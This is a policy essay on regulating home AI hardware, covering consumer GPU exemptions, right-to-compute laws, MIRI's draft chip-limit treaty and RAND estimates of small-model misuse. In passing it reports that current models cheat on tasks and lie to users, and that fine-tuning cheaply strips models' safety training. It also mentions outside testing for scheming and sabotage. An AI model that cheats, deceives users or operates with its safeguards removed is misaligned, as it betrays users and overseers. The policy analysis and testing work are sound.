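*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, contains the most detailed argument about consumer GPUs. Aarne and Petrie study a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips and arguably offer better value, so Aarne and Petrie ask whether governments should exempt them, register them or ban their sale to consumers. They conclude that an exemption would probably be enough.

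Aarne and Petrie argue that a state or large company that wanted to misuse gaming cards would need so many that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably notice, and there may not be enough cards in existence anyway. A criminal could easily get the few cards needed to fine-tune or run a model. But if the new security processors protected the weights of powerful models, they argue, the criminal would be unlikely to have a very dangerous model to run.

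Aarne and Petrie then suppose that a few cards do pose a serious threat. Restricting new cards would still achieve little, because recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. Police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, would have to deal with the criminals anyway. They conclude that restrictions on consumer GPUs would probably not do enough good to justify the administrative costs and the harm to trade and to people's access to computing.

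Much of this case depends on the weights of powerful models staying private. Companies already publish the weights of large models, so a criminal may not need to steal any, and the argument holds only to the extent that the published models are harmless. The point about recalls also weakens with time. Old cards fail and new ones are faster, so a limit on sales would have more effect after ten years than after one. But hobbyists keep finding ways to run bigger models on old hardware, which keeps the cards already in people's homes useful for longer.

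The exemption has conditions too. Aarne and Petrie want reasonable efforts to make consumer cards awkward to use in large clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. If necessary, officials could ask distributors for proof that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on fast networking or on general-purpose capability. This would push most consumer chips towards the design of game consoles, on which it is difficult to run arbitrary software. Gamers might hardly notice, but the tax would be a burden on people who run AI at home because they want to run software of their own choosing.

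### Montana's right to compute

Supporters of a "right to compute" begin their case with ownership. On April 16, 2025, Montana's governor signed a law that sharply limits government interference with computing, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). The law was the first of its kind in the United States. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana whose board includes the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov.

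The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computational resources as any tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure that help people compute, or store, send, create or use information. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks and machine learning. The definition does not depend on size, so it covers a graphics card or a downloaded model as well as an entire data centre.

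A state or local body may restrict people's ability to own computing resources privately or use them lawfully only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test applies to laws, local ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means.

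The act names four interests that qualify:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping nuisances that physical data centres create.

The list is open-ended. It doesn't mention catastrophic misuse of AI, but the preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. A court could well accept that as a fifth interest.

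The test resembles "strict scrutiny", which American courts apply to many laws that restrict speech. Courts review most economic regulation much less strictly. *The Right to Compute*, an essay that praises the Montana act, predicts that courts in the other 49 states would probably presume that the legislature had an adequate basis for its AI laws and uphold them. In Montana, the government would have to produce evidence to justify such laws.

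### A register of graphics cards under the Montana test

If a Montana agency required people to register an RTX 5090, or any faster card, under their name and address before using it, an owner who objected could invoke the act.

The agency might reply that the act doesn't apply, because it covers only measures that restrict owning or using a machine. A duty to send in a form might not count as such a restriction, but a ban on running unregistered cards clearly would. The agency could also argue that the act protects use "for lawful purposes", and that running an unregistered card is now unlawful. But on that reading the test would never apply to a new prohibition, so a court would more likely ask whether the use would be lawful without the disputed rule.

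The agency would then have to name a compelling interest. Stopping someone from secretly building a large cluster, or from using a home machine to help make a weapon, would probably be enough. Showing that the register was "demonstrably necessary" would be harder, because the agency would need evidence that privately owned gaming cards contribute to these dangers and that a register would reduce them. People planning a crime are the least likely to sign up, and most of the names would belong to gamers.

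The register would most likely fail in court because less restrictive means exist. Spot checks on distributors, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, could expose bulk buying without listing every household that owns a card. A duty to report only collections of 100 cards or more would also be far narrower, and much more likely to be upheld. At current prices, 100 RTX 5090s cost at least $500,000, so the duty would affect almost no hobbyists.

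The owner's protection also depends on who creates the register. The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could create a register by passing another statute. The legislature asserted in the act's findings that Montana's constitutional rights to property and free expression already include a right to use computing tools, but judges decide what the constitution means. The act also does not affect federal law. This is a serious limit for home users, because the strict treaty proposal mentioned earlier, with its threshold of about 48 gaming cards, would presumably take effect in the United States through federal law.

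A constitutional argument might also limit the federal government. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, suggests that freedom of speech could limit government caps on AI computation, because people use generative AI to make prose, images, music and video. The article presents this as an open question. Even if courts agreed, a register would be harder to challenge than a cap, since registered owners could still create whatever they liked.

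### Similar bills in other states

Supporters have had less success outside Montana. In New Hampshire they first tried to amend the state constitution to say that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Unlike an ordinary statute, an amendment would have bound the legislature too. The House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6*.

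A New Hampshire bill with a test like Montana's got further. The docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that a House committee backed the bill 15 to 0 and the full House passed it in March. The Senate Judiciary Committee then voted 5 to 0 to send it to interim study. The Senate agreed on May 14, and the bill did not become law.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would explicitly protect "possession" of a computational resource, as well as its use, development and deployment. But the bill's compelling-interest test would bind only local governments and state agencies, and its definition of a state agency excludes the legislature. The legislature could therefore still create a register of graphics cards by statute, though a city would find it hard to set one up on its own authority. A House committee approved an amended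 version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had not passed it by August, and the bill lapses if it doesn't become law before the legislative session ends on December 31.

An Idaho bill to prohibit regulation aimed specifically at AI failed in committee. Legislators in South Dakota and South Carolina have also considered right-to-compute bills.

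### Whom these laws protect

Critics say that right-to-compute laws will mainly benefit large companies, because the laws make it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports this objection and notes that the Montana act is almost identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. The laws are also appearing as the largest technology companies rush to build data centres.

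In *Interested Party Testimony*, Rutschilling (2026) urged Ohio senators, on behalf of the Ohio Environmental Council Action Fund, not to add the right-to-compute bill to a package of data-centre laws. Large data centres use one to five million gallons of water a day, Rutschilling told them, yet the bill's list of compelling interests doesn't include protecting a local water supply. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* that in November Ohio voters passed all 21 local measures to restrict or ban data centres. If the bill became law, such measures might have to meet the compelling-interest test.

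The Buckeye Institute's *HB392 Will Position Ohio as National Leader in AI* (2025) makes a similar point in support of the bill, arguing that it would give the AI sector certainty and prevent a patchwork of local rules. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* is consistent with this. Apart from the bill's two sponsors, the witnesses in favour came from five think tanks and advocacy groups and the state Chamber of Commerce, and the list includes no hobbyist groups.

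Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, argue that the right to compute also covers phones, laptops and home servers. Their main example of an infringement is a state requiring special approval for a family's home server or local AI system because it considers the system too powerful. They cite SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as a step in that direction. They concede that its thresholds were meant only for the largest developers, but argue that it would have made lower thresholds easier to pass later. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank in Florida, adds that the Montana act stops only broad, pre-emptive bans on tools. The state can still act against fraud, harassment and safety risks, and the act lists data-centre nuisances among the government's interests.

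These replies show that the laws cover home users, but the critics still seem right about who gains most. Data-centre developers already face local restrictions that they could challenge, while no threshold in force comes near an ordinary home machine. Legislators could protect homes without protecting data centres. The Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), part of an earlier cryptocurrency law, has a clause that stops towns and counties from preventing mining "at a private residence", with an exception. A right to compute with a similar clause, or with a limit of a few dozen cards, would cover Barkley and Chinault's family and leave data centres subject to ordinary local rules. Neither Montana's right-to-compute act nor the Ohio bill contains such a clause or limit.

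### Privately run models as a check on power

Supporters of the right to compute also worry about dependence on a few companies. Pluribus News describes a movement that wants to decentralise computing power, and Barkley and Chinault warn that limits on home hardware could force people to rely entirely on central cloud providers. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, discusses this concern in the most detail in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*.

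Raffel worries mainly about who gets paid when AI does people's work. If a company replaces an employee with a hosted AI system, the employee's wages in effect go to the AI provider. Across the economy, this could concentrate money and power in a few firms, and Raffel thinks it could happen even if the AI is less reliable than the people it replaces, as long as it is faster and cheaper. Users who depend on these providers also lose some control. Providers withdraw models that customers rely on, and they generally don't show how a model reasons or what it carries over between conversations.

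Running an open-weight model locally restores much of that control. Raffel adds that it would spread electricity use across the grid and might make it easier to rely on clean power. (Data-centre chips need less electricity for the same work, so total consumption could still rise.)

Raffel concedes that local models alone would not protect jobs, because an employer could replace workers with a local model as easily as with a hosted one. Raffel instead proposes a model that one person owns and keeps improving. It would learn its owner's writing style and preferences through fine-tuning. The model would make its owner more valuable if an employer could use it only by working with the owner. Owners would also need some way to stop others from stealing their models.

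This part of the argument is speculative. Employers often own what their staff produce at work, and they might demand a worker's personal model as a condition of employment. Raffel also does not claim the shift would be easy. It is still confusing to choose a model, a level of compression and the software to run it, and the companies that publish the best open-weight models may stop as costs rise. Raffel therefore wants much more public investment in open models.

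The argument about control holds even without personal models. A person who can run a good model at home has an alternative when a provider raises its prices, changes its rules or shuts down a service. This alternative has some value even to people who never use it, because a company that can lose customers has a reason to treat them better. Running a model locally also protects privacy, for example when a business can't send confidential drafts to an outside company.

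As with safety research, much of this benefit comes from open weights, which people can also run on rented chips. Owning the hardware matters when people can't trust the company that rents out the chips, because it can look at their work, refuse them as customers or receive a government order to do either. If a few companies owned all the machines that could run advanced AI, open weights would be much less of a safeguard.

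Designers of chip controls also take this danger seriously. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some forms of compute governance could centralise control over an increasingly important technology, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could concentrate information and power. Both therefore propose limiting oversight to the largest users. Raffel worries more about those users and would like people to depend on them less.

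### If home machines became dangerous

Advocates of compute governance already treat the exemption as provisional. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors want governments to review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. They accept that gaming cards and data-centre chips may become harder to separate, and that people could in principle link many gaming cards to train a model. They describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with $200 and a single GPU. They think that controls on chips can't reliably reach such small machines, and that governments would need other tools to limit the harm people could do with them.

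Those who would leave home computing alone mainly hope that defences can be built in time. The organisations with the most computing power would have the best models first, and could use them to prepare for dangers that will later come from cheap hardware. This can work only if there is enough time before those dangers arrive and the organisations spend it on defences.

Two of Baker and colleagues' methods, security features built into AI chips and devices that monitor traffic between chips, might also verify that a frontier model stays on approved hardware. That would help keep dangerous models out of homes, but it wouldn't work for models whose weights are already public. Aarne and Petrie would acknowledge the danger but still doubt that restricting new gaming cards is the right response.

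Even Montana's right-to-compute act would allow the state to restrict certain home machines if it could demonstrate that they threatened many lives and that nothing milder would work. A state can usually document fraud or deepfakes from past cases, but for a catastrophe that has never happened it would have to rely on experiments and forecasts, and a court might not accept those as a demonstration. Barkley and Chinault would allow fewer restrictions than the act does. They want laws to address harmful conduct instead of computing capacity, which would rule out most limits on hardware until somebody had misused it.

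Raffel finds it credible that language models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and considers open-weight models a greater risk because users can remove their safety training. Raffel proposes research into making that training so computationally demanding to remove that it isn't worth doing. Raffel thinks complete protection isn't feasible, but that keeping all models closed would sacrifice too much. Raffel doesn't say how much harm would change that judgement.

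## The case for strict limits on unregistered chips during a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere, possibly for decades. People who would leave home computing alone mostly expect AI's worst dangers to appear first in large data centres, giving everyone else time to prepare. MIRI doubts there will be enough time. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed plan for a chip limit low enough to come close to affecting home users. No government has adopted it, and its drafters say the political will does not yet exist.

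### From superintelligence to a limit on chips

The argument begins with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers train a model with an automatic process that adjusts its weights until it performs well, and nobody can read the model's goals from those weights or set them directly. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They think a superintelligence built with similar methods could wipe out humanity, on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else. In their view, even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt, because governments already guard against far smaller risks from nuclear power.

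A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Weights are also easy to copy, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. MIRI therefore wants to prevent anyone from training dangerous models, which is much easier than controlling every machine that could run one.

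The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability also keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls to a third each year, and Barnett, who also worked on the agreement, cites estimates of a threefold to sixtyfold reduction per year. If governments limited training computation to today's frontier level, better methods would soon produce more capable models within the same limit. MIRI concludes that the limit must start well below the frontier and that governments must restrict research too.

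Critics mostly dispute the first step. A Lawfare review of the book that made MIRI's case to the public lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. MIRI is also increasingly isolated within AI safety, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. But the later steps don't depend on the risk of extinction. Anyone who thinks some future model would be too dangerous to release, for whatever reason, has the same difficulty knowing beforehand how much training is too much.

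### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The agreement has three limits on training:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over the code. American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in person at the site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may further train a model that existed before the agreement. Governments can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but they can forbid large improvements to them.
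- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, unless the coalition's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

The top limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took about three times the top limit. People could keep using it and every other existing model.

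To enforce these limits, governments would register every "covered chip cluster", a group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. They would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a data centre and use them remotely.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a job together over any network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because the links in AI data centres are faster than that and almost all home internet connections are slower.

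MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) added a second limit of 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without it, someone could train a large model across thousands of secret clusters, each just under the limit on computing speed. MIRI estimates that the memory limit would make them use five times as many sites at nearly twice the cost.

### What the limits would mean at home

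The speed limit equals about 48 gaming cards. At current prices, 48 RTX 5090s would cost at least $240,000. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement rates an H100 at 3 to 10 times most consumer PC hardware, which puts the limit at 48 to 160 home machines. Nearly all home-scale compute is below the limit.

The memory limit could affect more people, depending on what it counts. MIRI describes it as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind in data-centre chips. Gaming cards and the small desktops described earlier use other kinds. But the new definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could include those kinds too. In that case, 40 RTX 5090s would hold exactly 1,280 GB, and a 41st would exceed the limit.

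Ten desktops with 128 GB each hold 1,280 GB, the same as 16 H100s, so an eleventh would make them a covered cluster if their shared memory counts. Eleven of the cheapest cost about $38,500, while 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together, the desktops would do only about as much arithmetic as one or two H100s. A rule meant to expose secret training networks could therefore cover a small business that bought desktops to run large models. MIRI could avoid this by counting only high-bandwidth memory or by exempting slow machines.

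The training limits are also far from what most hobbyists do. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second.

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips run at 50% of peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100. The table uses the slower rate.

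| Training limit | One gaming card | 24 cards | 16 H100s, or about 48 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: approval needed | 2.4 years | 5 weeks | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on further training of existing models | 24 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban on all training | 240 years | 10 years | 5 years |

The four-hour fine-tuning job described earlier uses about one five-thousandth of the lowest limit, but a hobbyist with 24 cards could cross that limit in just over five weeks. The owner would not have to register the cards, but would need American and Chinese inspectors to come to the house and approve the run.

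Buying hardware could also become harder. Under the agreement, governments would track every new AI chip from the factory until someone installed it in a registered cluster. The definition of an AI chip includes GPUs and may include other hardware that people can repurpose for AI, but nobody has written the annex that would give the details. If the annex covers gaming cards, hobbyists could keep the ones they have but might not be able to buy new ones. Gaming cards would stay on sale if it covers only chips with high-bandwidth memory.

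Retired data-centre chips would stay regulated until officials certified their destruction, and nobody could resell their parts without permission. That would largely end the trade in second-hand V100s and A100s.

The phrase "in the same place" also needs work. The agreement gives three servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, as an example of a covered cluster. Taken literally, the rule would also cover a block of flats where fifty residents each own a top gaming card. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since they say they want a limit that ordinary people would never cross by accident.

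### The eight-GPU figure

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, suggests a different and widely known limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. The book says it should be illegal to have "nine GPUs that powerful in your garage" without international monitoring. Some readers took this as a ban on gaming PCs.

The book's limit of eight GPUs refers to data-centre chips. Its website, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, specifies H100s and says that nine would cost at least $270,000. Eight H100s equal about 24 gaming cards, while a normal gaming PC has one. The limit also applies only to unmonitored chips, so someone could own more if the international authority monitored them.

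The worry about home computing still has some basis, because the largest hobbyist set-ups would be at or above the book's limit of eight H100s. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the same website, explains that its own limit of 16 is twice what the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues keep 16 but say that the coalition might have to reduce it to eight.

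Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a limit set too low would keep a few people from pursuing interesting projects. They would still rather err on that side, because they believe that everyone will die if the limit is too high.

### Whether the limit would have to keep falling

If methods keep improving, a fixed limit on chips becomes less protective every year. At the slowest of Barnett's rates, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep the same protection. The limit of 48 gaming cards would fall to 16 after one year, about five after two and fewer than two after three. It would fall below one card in the fourth year, or within the first year at the fastest rate.

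This calculation assumes 16 H100s is exactly the right limit today, whereas MIRI deliberately set it low and hopes there is some margin. But the calculation shows why the agreement restricts research. Scher and colleagues write that without those restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would "eventually become dangerous". They don't know whether anyone could monitor such computers, and they call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. Barnett likewise thinks controlling AI through chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

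MIRI is therefore not asking for surveillance of home computers, and it wants an early halt partly so that such surveillance won't be needed. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also on the book's website, predicts that an early halt would have "minimal impact on consumer hardware" and that later plans would restrict personal freedom more.

Some of the margin has already gone, because MIRI based its figures on 2025 methods and training has since become more efficient. If efficiency has tripled since the agreement came out that November, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves roughly what 3 × 10^24 FLOP did then, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. If it has improved sixtyfold, the equivalent is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

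The agreement's permission for home inference also depends on the assumption, made in 2025, that existing models are safe for anyone to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a cluster below the memory limit. If a dangerous model became public, the limit on chips would not stop people from running it. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, which Barnett thinks might be too hard.

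Barnett would also like governments to act before any halt, for example by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips in data centres instead. Barnett thinks the downsides of such measures are small. How much they would affect hobbyists again depends on whether "AI chips" includes gaming cards, and renting does not provide the privacy and independence that many hobbyists buy hardware for.

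The idea of tracking chips has defenders outside MIRI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, another proposal for an American-Chinese deal, against critics who call it an "Orwellian dystopia". Keeping lists of chips in data centres is much like other industrial regulation. That comparison becomes less convincing as the limit on unregistered chips falls, and would fail if the limit reached a single gaming card.

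### Whether a higher limit would do

A reader of MIRI's *New Report*, which announced the agreement, objected that 16 H100s is too strict. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years, and none of those runs has caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested a limit at which matching today's frontier would take 50 years, even if methods became ten times as efficient. At 50% of peak speed, that gives:

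5 × 10^26 ÷ 10 ÷ (50 × 3.15 × 10^7 × 0.5 × 10^15) ≈ 64 H100s, or about 190 gaming cards.

MIRI replied that the two sides had different targets in mind. The agreement tries to keep unregistered chips from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs. MIRI also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the reader's answer from 64 H100s to 32. Under MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months instead of two years, and six months is a much more practical length for a secret run.

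So the dispute is about whether 10^24 FLOP is the right target. Models trained with hundreds of times more computation have not been catastrophic, which counts against it. When MIRI chose the figure, it agreed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that they may be close. AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological weapons, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake. It admits that its own figure is a gamble too, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take.

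The estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain over 50 years is also far too low unless the research restrictions work. If efficiency tripled each year, a tenfold gain would take about two years. At that rate, the choice between 16 and 64 H100s matters less than it seems, because better methods would make up the fourfold difference in 15 months. Neither limit would last without effective restrictions, but a limit of 64 might be safe for a long time if the restrictions hold.

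The higher limit is easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16. A limit that governments can't enforce still deters law-abiding people, but they are the least likely to train a superintelligence in secret.

Almost all home users are below both limits, so few would notice the difference. A limit of 64 would mostly benefit small companies and universities. According to MIRI's summary, 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

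### Restrictions on research

The research restrictions would affect hobbyists more than the limit on chips would, because they apply whatever hardware someone owns. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal "for people to continue publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques". The agreement would place some restricted research under official monitoring and ban the rest, along with publishing, teaching or hosting it.

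The earlier draft on the book's website restricted "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". That describes QLoRA and Unsloth, the tools that made fine-tuning possible on one or two cards. The narrower November 2025 text covers methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop it. It also covers ways of spreading training across many sites to escape monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

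It isn't clear how this would apply to the hobbyists' best-known work. QLoRA saves a lot of memory but not much arithmetic, so officials could argue either way. YaRN, which lets models handle longer texts, arguably makes them more capable. llama.cpp seems least likely to be covered because it only runs finished models. But the drafters' commentary is broader than the treaty's text and says the ban must include better algorithms for inference. It also mentions consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as a subject officials might add later.

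A hobbyist could thus legally fine-tune a model at home but break the law by testing a new training method on the same card and posting the results. Ideas like the one that bloc97 shared on Reddit in 2023 might need clearance first, and a forum that hosted a banned method could be liable too. Any training job that spread across the internet and used more than about 48 gaming cards in total would count as one covered cluster, even if each card was in a different home. Its members could not put all those homes into a registered facility, so they would have to stop. (Later sections examine whether pooled training and small experiments can help frontier AI.)

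MIRI has a serious reason for restricting research so heavily. If methods improve freely, every limit on chips eventually fails, and a useful method can come from someone with very little hardware. But it would be hard to enforce such rules on hobbyists. MIRI's plan relies on interviews, whistleblowers and the small number of leading researchers, which MIRI estimates in the hundreds or thousands. It estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, too many to interview. For most hobbyists, the restrictions would work mainly by making it illegal to publish, which would slow the exchange of ideas but wouldn't stop a determined person from working alone.

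American courts might also object to a ban on publishing AI methods. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question for many more people.

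## The case for regulating models and harmful uses instead of hardware

MIRI wants to limit chips because of what a future model might do. Other researchers focus on harms that people can already cause with small models, and conclude that hardware limits can't prevent them. They would put duties on developers who publish models, websites that distribute them, and people who build or keep models for abuse. They would also strengthen the defences of the people and organisations that criminals target.

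Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, makes the most detailed case. Puri, of the American research institute RAND, studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which fit on one gaming card at 4 bits per parameter. The paper adds measurements to an earlier warning, in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), that small and open models were undermining rules built around large, trackable clusters.

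### A tenfold fall in size

Puri averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests, which included mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. The scores came from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. For each date, Puri took all the models that had beaten a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year, and it also fell for higher and lower averages.

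A tenfold fall in model size makes a big difference to which models people can run at home. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters is slightly too big for an RTX 5090, while one with 7 billion fits on most recent laptops.

However, the data seem to end around spring 2025, and the best average on the leaderboard was only 52%. Open models have improved greatly since, so the study probably understates what a home machine can now run. Developers may also have trained some models on material resembling the tests, which would inflate the scores. Puri acknowledges this, and found similar trends on each test separately.

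### Four simulated campaigns

Puri next estimated how much computing power a criminal would need for four kinds of campaign, using real cases to set the scale:

- phishing emails to about 1,000 employees over two weeks, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million
- 65,000 social media posts in two weeks, the output of a network of automated accounts around the Brexit referendum
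- about 100,000 fake nude images, based on the DeepNude app of 2019
- a phone call in a cloned voice, for which the software has to understand the victim, write an answer and speak it within a second or two.

Puri measured the computation needed for each kind of text, image and audio on a V100, the old data-centre card that hobbyists buy second-hand. Puri then simulated each campaign many times, varying message length, model size and other factors, and widened the ranges tenfold at both ends to allow for extra work, such as researching the victims, and for savings from better software.

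A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could cover much of each range. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri puts their price on eBay at a few thousand dollars.

The speeds reported earlier for home desktops support this. 65,000 posts of up to 100 tokens each come to at most 6.5 million tokens. The Corsair desktop would generate that many in less than four days, even one post at a time.

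But writing the messages is only part of a campaign, and some of the other work doesn't depend much on having a good graphics card. Puri's phishing simulation assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's email accounts. The Brexit network used 13,000 accounts, which somebody had to create and keep open.

The study also assumes that small models can carry out these campaigns. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters changed people's political views more than a control condition did, and others in which people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time. The evidence on phishing emails is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a large hosted model. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved this assumption. It is safer now, since both text models Puri measured date from 2023.

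### Why a lower compute threshold would not help

Governments could in theory lower their compute thresholds enough to cover such campaigns. Puri argues that this would do too much damage, because five ordinary business and academic jobs all need more computation than any of the campaigns.

The table checks that comparison. Puri gives the figures for the five jobs. The two campaign figures come from Puri's assumptions about the number of messages, their length and the size of the model, at two FLOP per parameter for each token written. For example, the highest figure for the posts is:

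100,000 posts × 100 tokens × 2 × 30 billion parameters = 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

| Job | Trillions of FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a call centre with 20 staff | 10 to 100 |
| Checking a day's email for phishing at a company of 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| **Writing the phishing emails** | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| **Writing the disinformation posts** | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
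| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1 million to 10 million |

Puri's claim is wrong as stated. Transcribing the calls takes far less computation than writing the posts. The email-checking figure is also wrong, because 1,000 people who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens in total, not 800,000. Correcting it raises that row to about 10,000, still only the bottom of the range for the posts. Of the five jobs, only training the recommendation engine clearly takes more computation than both text campaigns.

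Puri's conclusion still holds, because it requires only that harmful and ordinary jobs overlap in how much computation they use. The hobbyist's four-hour fine-tuning job described earlier takes about 2 million trillion FLOP, more than three times the highest estimate for the disinformation posts. A limit low enough to stop the posts would therefore also stop the hobbyist's job and much of the protein research.

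Such a threshold would also be about 170,000 times lower than the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU's lighter duties begin. It would have to count inference, too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing training thresholds ignore inference. Enforcing the lower threshold would mean metering what people do on their own computers.

Puri accepts that compute limits still help against harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. For other harms, Puri suggests looking at what models can do and how society can defend itself.

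### Tests before a developer releases the weights

One option is to require developers to test a model before they publish its weights. Testers have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that users can trivially disable any filter that runs outside an open-weight model, and fine-tuning can remove the model's own refusals. For a realistic test, testers therefore first fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests, then measure how much it helps with tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon.

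Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American AI company tested its two Inkling models in 2026. The company made versions that complied with harmful requests and compared them with other open-weight models. It also gave four outside organisations early access, including FAR.AI, which tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which tested them for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

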